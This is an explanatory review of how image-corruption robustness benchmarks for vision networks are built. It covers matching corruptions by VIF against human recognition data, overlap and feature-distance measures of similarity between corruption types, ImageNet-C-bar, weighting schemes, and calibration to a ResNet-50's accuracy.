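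This left 7,718 participants, with about 70,000 responses to corrupted pictures and about 50,000 to clean ones. Each person gave only about 16 responses, so no individual's eyesight or habits could affect the averages much. People used their own screens, so conditions were less controlled than in a laboratory. Because the exposure was short, the experiment measured recognition at a glance, and someone with more time might recognize objects at a higher Δv.

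### Fourteen curves that should have been one

If Δv were a common scale of recognizability, all 14 curves of human accuracy would coincide. At a Δv of 0.8, for example, people would recognize the same share of objects in noisy, blurred, frosted and recoloured pictures.

The curves share a general shape. Accuracy falls slowly while Δv is small, then drops quickly after a turning point. For uniform noise, that point is at a Δv of about 0.8. But the curves coincide only within two groups, where Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant differences:

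- four noises: shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform
- five blurs: plain, median, Gaussian, glass and defocus

The curves of the other five types (motion blur, brightness, frost, hue and saturation change, and colour jitter) have different turning points and slopes. Δv therefore fails as a common scale for the whole set, although it may work within a family.

Agreement among the noises is a fairly easy test to pass, since PSNR might align the curves of such similar corruptions just as well. The blurs are a harder test, because a median filter tends to keep sharp edges that a Gaussian blur softens, and glass blur shuffles nearby pixels. Motion blur falls outside the group and has its own curve, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate its family.

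The earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues indicates how much corruption types can differ. About 2,000 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and decided whether they contained a car. For each corruption type, Hu and colleagues looked for the Δv at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the original pictures. They repeated the experiment with four corruption types on the low-resolution pictures of CIFAR-10.

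| Corruption type | Limit on ImageNet (Δv) | Limit on CIFAR-10 (Δv) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Change of red, green and blue values | 0.82 | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |

The limits in each column differ, whereas they would be about equal if Δv were a common scale of recognizability. In a benchmark matched at a Δv of 0.8, the colour jitter and contrast changes would be strong enough to make people less accurate, but the noise, JPEG compression and blur would not. The limits also depend on the images. JPEG compression has nearly the highest limit on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10.

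The individual numbers are not reliable to two decimal places. For brightness, the paper gives 0.80 in its text and 0.87 in its table. Hu and colleagues also looked for the point at which people stopped giving the same answer as for the original picture. For contrast, that point was 0.28, far below the accuracy limit of 0.77. People can change their answers without becoming less accurate, but in such an easy task the two limits should be fairly close, so random variation has probably shifted at least one of them. A limit based on significance also depends on the number of responses, since a small drop in accuracy takes more data to detect.

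Hu and colleagues tested whether the human curves would hold for new pictures from the same collection. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found that the curves for both agreed with the curve for the full set. This check is weak because each subset was compared with the full set it came from, and two 60% subsets must share some pictures.

### Machines at the same visual change

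A scale that works for people within one family of corruptions may not work for machines. Gaussian and uniform noise had the same effect on people at equal Δv. They also affected the networks in Shen and colleagues' study alike up to a Δv of about 0.8, but above that the networks were more accurate under uniform noise. Matching the two noises by Δv would therefore be fair by the human standard and would reveal a real difference in how they affect the networks.

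Shen and colleagues use two indices to compare each network with people. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index is the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the model's curve. The Model Robustness Superiority Index is the share of the area under the model's curve that lies above the human curve. None of the networks, all from 2024 or earlier, matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people above a Δv of about 0.85, where human accuracy was falling fast.

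### What overlapping intervals can establish

Shen and colleagues treat two curves as equivalent if their 83% confidence intervals overlap. The unusual percentage has a simple origin. Suppose two estimates have the same standard error *e*. Each 83% interval extends about 1.37*e* to either side, so the intervals separate once the estimates differ by about 2.74*e*. A standard test at the 5% level requires a difference of

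$$
1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times e\approx 2.77\,e
$$

The two rules are therefore almost the same. In *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on measuring biodiversity, MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) confirmed by simulation that intervals of about this size also work for skewed distributions. They did not study how often the rule misses real differences.

The main concern in comparing the two groups is missing a real difference. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the data are too few to reveal one. To argue for equality, a researcher should use an equivalence test, which involves deciding in advance on the largest difference that would be too small to matter and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger.

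The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, people recognize 80% of the objects under one noise and 74% under another at the same Δv, and each figure has a standard error of 3 points. The 83% intervals, about 76% to 84% and 70% to 78%, overlap, so the two noises would count as similar. But the 90% interval for the difference, which an equivalence test uses, runs from about −1 to 13 points. If differences of up to 5 points are acceptable, the data don't establish that the two noises are equivalent.

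A standard error of 3 points is realistic. The 70,000 responses amount to about 5,000 per corruption type, or 125 per bin if spread evenly. With 125 independent responses, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.6 points. The smooth curve lowers this error by drawing on neighbouring bins, but the error also rises because typically five people judged the same picture, so their responses are not fully independent.

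The fitting method also brings the curves together. Every accuracy curve starts at the accuracy on clean pictures, and the algorithm fixes the value in the last bin, so curves for any two corruption types will be close at both ends and only the middle tests whether they agree. The requirement that curves within a group overlap along the whole range supports the groups, because a real difference could show up at many points. The most cautious reading is that Δv is roughly comparable within each group, with differences of several percentage points still possible.

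The differences between groups don't have this weakness, because a significant difference is positive evidence. The 14 types form 91 pairs, so a few could differ by chance at the 5% level. But chance is unlikely to explain why five types differ from all the others, especially since the limits were also widely separated in the car experiment.

### Pictures that reach the same score in different ways

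The curves may differ partly because the pictures at the same Δv show different scenes for different corruption types. The random settings determine which photographs appear at each Δv. A large visual change from brightness probably comes more often from photographs that were already bright, while heavy noise can damage almost any photograph. Corrupting the same photographs to the same Δv with every type would remove this difference, although some photographs might not reach the target under every type.

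Colour is another possible cause. VIF is normally computed from brightness alone, so it can miss a change of hue that affects recognition. This might help explain why colour jitter has the lowest limit in the car experiment.

Δv is also 0 when stronger contrast raises a picture's VIF above 1. This is usually sensible for recognition, since a clearer picture should be no harder to name. But VIF adds up information over the whole picture, so a gain in one place can cancel a loss in another. Suppose the two halves of a photograph hold equal amounts of information, and a corruption raises the information from the background half by 20% and lowers the information from the half with the object by 20%. The VIF is 1 and Δv is 0, although the object is harder to see.

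Shen and colleagues restrict their method to corruptions that suit VIF, which excludes warps such as the elastic transformation. The experiment omits seven of ImageNet-C's 15 standard types: zoom blur, snow, fog, contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression. The car experiment covers contrast and JPEG, but for a much easier task. Fog therefore has no human curve, although it is the type on which LPIPS and VIF should disagree most.

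### Other metrics on the same responses

The experiment tested only VIF. Shen and colleagues preferred it to LPIPS and other neural-network metrics because they could tell from VIF's mathematical definition which corruptions it suits, while the corruptions a learned metric suits may depend unpredictably on its training data. They leave other metrics to future work.

Comparing VIF with other metrics would need no new participants, because the human responses are published. A researcher could compute PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for the same pictures and, for each metric, fit one curve of human accuracy to all 14 corruption types together and then a separate curve to each type. The closer the single curve comes to predicting the responses as well as the separate curves do, the closer the metric is to a common scale. Without this comparison, VIF's failure is little evidence about whether another metric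 would do better, because the gaps between VIF's curves could be the widest of the four metrics or the narrowest.

### Using human accuracy as the scale

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) orders distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy rather than by a quality metric. Its data come from an existing laboratory experiment with 16 categories, in which four people saw each combination of distortion type and level.

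They first convert each accuracy *p* to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The score of a distorted set is then

$$
\Delta=\frac{\bar{l}_d-\bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}
$$

where the two means are the average logits for distorted and undistorted pictures, and *s_ud* is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures. As an invented example, let people average a logit of 2.94 on clean pictures (an accuracy of about 95%), with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers the average logit to 0.85 (about 70%) scores (0.85 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −4.2.

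A moderate blur, a filter that leaves only fine detail, and a distortion that scrambles the picture locally look very different but can have similar scores on this scale. The scale also gives a principled cutoff for the hardest corruptions. People recognized images no better than chance in 11 of the 65 combinations of corruption type and level, and Xu and colleagues exclude these from their comparisons of people and machines.

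On a scale of this kind, corruption types with equal scores are equally recognizable by construction, which is not true of VIF. But each score describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't be used to adjust the severity of a single image. Every new distortion or setting also requires new participants. With only four people per combination, the scores are less precise than their formula suggests.

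People's errors can differ somewhat between two corruptions even when the images are equally recognizable. Xu and colleagues compared uniform noise with blur at moderate difficulty. Under each corruption, people tended to miss the same pictures as one another, but they gave the same wrong answer much more often under noise.

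## Choosing and weighting corruption types by how similar they are

Robustness benchmarks usually report an average over all corruption types, so the result depends on which types they include, even when severity levels are matched. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four types of blur among its 15 corruptions, so noise and blur make up 47% of the average. If a model that is robust to one type of noise is usually robust to the others, the average counts the same ability three times.

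The following accuracies are invented. Model A is better at noise and blur, and model B is better at the other eight types.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three noises | 60% | 50% |
| Each of the four blurs | 60% | 50% |
| Each of the other eight types | 50% | 56% |
| Plain average over 15 types | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Average over ten families | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Average over ImageNet-C's four groups | 55.0% | 53.0% |

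Model A scores higher on the plain average, but model B scores higher if the noises are treated as one family, the blurs as another, and each remaining type as its own. Averaging over the benchmark's official groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) puts model A ahead again, because each group has three or four types and so the weights barely differ from those in the plain average. Since the ranking depends on the grouping, a benchmark builder needs a good reason for putting types together.

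### Shared benefit from training

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici count two corruption types as similar if training on one makes a network more robust to the other. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), they define a model's robustness *R* to a corruption type as its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. To compare types 1 and 2, they train three copies of one network: *m*₁ with type 1 applied to half of its training images, *m*₂ with type 2 applied to half, and a standard copy on clean images only. The overlapping score is

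$$
O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{\mathrm{std}}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}
$$

The first fraction is the improvement on type 2 from training on type 1, divided by the improvement from training on type 2 itself. In an invented example, type 1 is a noise and type 2 is a blur. On blurred images, the standard copy keeps 40% of its clean accuracy, the copy trained on noise keeps 55%, and the copy trained on blur keeps 90%. Training on noise therefore gives 15 of the 50 points gained by training on blur, a fraction of 0.3. If the corresponding fraction for noisy images is 0.2, the overlapping score is 0.25. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and 0 means no shared benefit.

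Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This meant training about thirty networks, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. Two network designs gave very similar scores. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped considerably. Blurs overlapped more with the rest of the benchmark than brightness did, so a good ImageNet-C average is better evidence of robustness to blur than to brightness changes.

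To check this imbalance, they compared the eight types with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) with the other seven. A standard ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 81 on the first group and 73 on the second. Four training methods known to improve robustness lowered the error by 10 to 22 points on the first group but by only 5 to 10 on the second. The first group had more room for improvement, but its relative reductions were also larger (12–27% against 7–14%).

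Laugros and colleagues attribute this directly to the benchmark's imbalance, since researchers had used ImageNet-C to judge most of these methods. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Noise and blur may be easier to fix through training, and one of the methods trains on noise. The comparison also pools brightness with six other types, so it doesn't show how much performance on brightness alone improved.

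The overlapping score is less reliable for mild corruptions. If the standard network already handles brightness well, training on brightness may improve it only slightly, which makes the denominator small. With a denominator of 0.02, a chance difference of 0.01 in the numerator changes the fraction by 0.5. Severity therefore affects how similar two types appear, and a builder should match severity levels before measuring overlap.

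A benchmark can also miss a kind of corruption. Laugros and colleagues found two corruptions that had no overlap with any ImageNet-C type. One puts a border of a single shade around the picture, and the other covers part of the picture with a square of a single shade. Three of the four robust models did worse on both than the standard ResNet-50. With the square, their corruption errors were 69, 71 and 72, compared with 63 for the ResNet-50.

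### Testing whether balance helps

Balance is only useful if it makes the benchmark's results more informative. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with five collections of unusual but uncorrupted images, such as sketches, artistic renditions and objects seen from odd angles.

They sorted 40 corruption types into six categories by their overlapping scores. Across 21 networks, robustness to two types from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for types from different categories. They then drew thousands of small benchmarks from the 40 types and measured how closely each benchmark's results agreed with the networks' robustness on the five collections.

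Covering more categories improved the agreement. Benchmarks of six corruption types had an average correlation of 0.668 when the types came from two categories, 0.694 with three and 0.716 with all six. Spreading the types evenly across categories also helped. Among benchmarks of 12 types covering all six categories, the correlation was 0.740 with two types per category and 0.680 for the most uneven selections.

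The best balanced benchmark used 18 corruption types, three per category, and had a correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for its companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. The exception was ImageNet-V2, a collection made by repeating ImageNet's original selection process, where both existing benchmarks predicted robustness better than the balanced ones. Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for this. Overall, balance modestly improves how well a benchmark predicts the behaviour of networks, not of people.

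### Distance between corruptions in a network's features

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measure similarity without training a new network for every type. They take a classifier that has seen no corrupted images and use its last hidden layer, which turns an image *x* into a list of features *h*(*x*). A transform *t* is any way of altering an image. Its position in their feature space is the average change it causes over a sample of images:

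$$
f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(t(x))-h(x)\right]
$$

Two transforms are similar if they are close together in this space. LPIPS also compares network features, but it measures only how far an image has moved from the original, while this space also records the direction. Two corruption types can therefore be equally severe but not at all similar. For example, if noise changes two features by (3, 0) and blur changes them by (0, 3), both move the features a distance of 3, but the two transforms are about 4.2 apart.

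Mintun and colleagues used the space to study data augmentation, which means training a network on randomly altered copies of its images. They suspected that an augmentation helps against a corruption when the two look alike. Their minimal sample distance compares the average position of a corruption *c* with the closest member of a set *S* of sampled augmentations:

$$
d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in S}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\rVert
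$$

The distance measure uses the closest sample, not the average, because networks can learn from rare examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, their error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily as that share fell, so accuracy predicted from it would have fallen steadily too.

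The main test combined nine basic alterations, such as rotation and shifts, into 512 augmentation schemes for CIFAR-10. A smaller minimal sample distance to a corruption generally went with lower error on it. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

Some corruptions are similar in ways their names don't suggest. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur, and training on the resulting images improved accuracy on motion blur. Researchers normally remove a benchmark's own corruptions from their training data to keep the test fair, but this doesn't exclude very similar corruptions like this one.

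### ImageNet-C-bar

If a training method succeeds on ImageNet-C because its augmentations resemble the benchmark's corruptions, its advantage should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to test this. They proceeded as follows:

1. They programmed 30 new corruption types at ten strengths each, all mild enough for people to make out the picture.
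2. For each type, they formed sets of five strengths whose errors on a baseline network were spread about as widely as those of ImageNet-C's levels.
3. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten types, each with an average baseline error within 1% of ImageNet-C's.
4. They measured how far each new type was from the nearest ImageNet-C type in the feature space.
5. They kept the ten types that contributed most to this distance, at the strengths that brought the average error closest to ImageNet-C's.

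The third step is needed because stronger corruptions also tend to lie further away, so a search based on distance alone would pick the harshest ones. The severities come from a network's error rather than from an image quality metric. The match holds only for the average, as the baseline network's error is 32.4% on sparkles but 84.7% on concentric sine waves.

Each training method in the table was developed or tested elsewhere as a way to improve robustness. Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, ANT adds noise that a second network has learned to make harmful, and AugMix layers several simple alterations.

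| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new benchmark. Patch Gaussian's advantage over the baseline shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.1. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness doesn't depend mainly on augmentation and found no consistent loss. This supports the view that the new corruptions are unfamiliar to the augmented networks, not just harder.

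The new benchmark also double counts similar corruptions. Its types were selected to be far from those in ImageNet-C but not from each other, and the final ten include blue, brown, plasma and Perlin noise. Results also depend heavily on individual types. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%. Blue noise is arguably a dark version of impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure did not capture the similarity.

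### People and networks group corruptions differently

Families can also be based on human responses. Shen and colleagues found that four types of noise affected people similarly at equal VIF, as did five types of blur. They suggest reusing human data within such a group to run fewer experiments. They also propose a quick test for finding groups, in which participants look at corrupted pictures and judge whether the same corruption produced them. If participants do no better than chance, the types count as similar. The test takes about 5 minutes, compared with 5.5 hours for the full recognition experiment. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss types that look different but make objects equally hard to recognize.

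Grouping corruptions by human judgements doesn't always give the same result as grouping them by their effects on networks. People group glass blur with defocus and Gaussian blur, but for the augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, it behaves more like a noise, probably because it shuffles neighbouring pixels. In a benchmark with one noise family and one blur family, the placement of glass blur would therefore depend on the criterion used.

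Training a network on one type of noise can fail to make it robust to another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise and tested it on images with uniform noise. The network did no better than guessing among 16 categories, although the two noises look much the same to people. This seems to contradict the strong overlap between noises that Laugros and colleagues found.

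Differences in the experiments may explain the conflict. Geirhos and colleagues trained their network only on noisy images, while half of the training images in the overlap experiments were clean. The images with uniform noise were also grey and had only 30% of their original contrast, so the type of noise was not the only thing new to the network. Even so, how much training on one corruption type helps with another evidently depends on how the network is trained, not just on the two types.

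The right criterion depends on what the average is for. The evidence from natural images gives good reason to use overlap for predicting how networks will perform under new conditions. Grouping corruptions by how they affect people makes more sense for comparing machines with people. However, it is a poor basis for leaving types out of a machine test, because two noises that affect people equally may still expose different weaknesses in a network.

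### Turning similarity into weights

A builder can weight types by similarity without sorting them into strict families. One simple rule divides each type's weight by the sum of its similarities to all types, including itself. Suppose three noises have similarities of 0.9 with one another and 0 with everything else. Each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.36, so their combined weight is 1.07, about the same as one isolated type. If the noises were less similar, their combined weight would rise gradually towards 3.

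Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, set out what a good weighting rule should guarantee. Near-copies of a task should get nearly equal weights, a small change in a task should change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy should not affect the weights of tasks that are very different from it. They prove that such rules exist when tasks can be represented as points in Euclidean space. The benchmark's designer still has to choose the distance, so the theory doesn't determine whether glass blur is closer to noise or to blur.

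Nash averaging avoids that choice by deriving the weights from the models' scores. It treats evaluation as a game between a player who picks models and a player who picks tasks, and it adjusts for redundant tasks. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) recommends the method for diverse sets of models and tasks but warns that the weights depend on which models take part and that users lose control over them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method unaffected by copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. For example, a benchmark for a car that often drives in fog should give fog more weight, however many similar corruption types it contains.

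### Calibrating to a reference model's error

The main alternative to matching corruptions by a perceptual metric is to calibrate them so that a chosen network is equally accurate on each. This calibration uses a reference network to choose the images, whereas AlexNet normalization uses one to rescale the scores. In *CCC*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used calibration for Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for models that adapt during use. These models process a long stream of images, so a sudden change in difficulty could look like a failure to adapt.

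*RDumb* (2023), a later paper by the same group, describes the full procedure. Each image gets two ImageNet-C corruptions, one after the other, each at a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Each corruption therefore has 21 settings, and each pair has 441 combinations. Press and colleagues applied every combination to 5,000 images and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Across 210 ordered pairs of corruption types, this makes 463 million images, the total they report.

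The benchmark then moves from one corruption to the next along a path through these combinations. The path starts with the first corruption alone, and each step either weakens the first by 0.25 or strengthens the second by 0.25, until only the second remains. The program picks the path whose average accuracy is closest to a target of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Because it matches only the average, individual steps can be easier or harder than the target.

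The unadapted ResNet-50 has average accuracies of 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% on the finished streams, close to the targets. At the hard level, however, every path runs through 41 settings, from one corruption at full strength to the other at full strength, which limits how closely the program can match the target there.

Calibrating to accuracy needs no human participants, and it works for warps and combined corruptions, which some quality metrics handle badly. It also suits the benchmark's purpose, because steady difficulty makes it easier to see when an adaptation method collapses. On an older stream made by joining ImageNet-C's level 5 sets, an adaptation method called ETA reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. On the medium level of the new benchmark, ETA fell to 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted network. However, the new streams are also ten times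 as long, which gives a method more time to fail.

The calibration is circular when used to study which corruptions are hardest for a network. Like any matching by a model's own error, it removes ResNet-50's weaknesses from the results. For another network, the results show only how its weaknesses differ from ResNet-50's. Suppose such a network has 30% accuracy on noise and 20% on blur, with both corruptions set so that ResNet-50 has 17%. The network is more accurate than ResNet-50 on both, by a wider margin on noise, but noise may not be easier for it than blur, because the noisy images may be less damaged.

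How difficult a stream is also depends on the network, so calibrating on ResNet-50 does not give a general level of difficulty. Press and colleagues ran nine unadapted networks on the medium streams, and their accuracies ranged from 12.2% to 47.8%. One network beat another by 47.8% to 38.9% on the medium streams but trailed it by 15.6% to 24.3% on the hard ones. However, Press and colleagues report that vision transformers, a different kind of network, also have stable accuracy along the streams. This is an appropriate check, because stable accuracy in an unrelated network suggests that the calibration captures more than ResNet-50's own weaknesses.

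Researchers still use this approach. *RDumb++* (2026) tests new adaptation methods on the medium streams with a ResNet-50, the network used for the calibration. Reusing that network does little harm, since the test compares ways of adapting it, not corruption types. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also uses a simpler test of four corruptions on which the unadapted model's accuracy is below 10%, to keep difficulty consistent. This ceiling is a much looser calibration, because a corruption that leaves 9% accuracy counts the same as one that leaves 1%.
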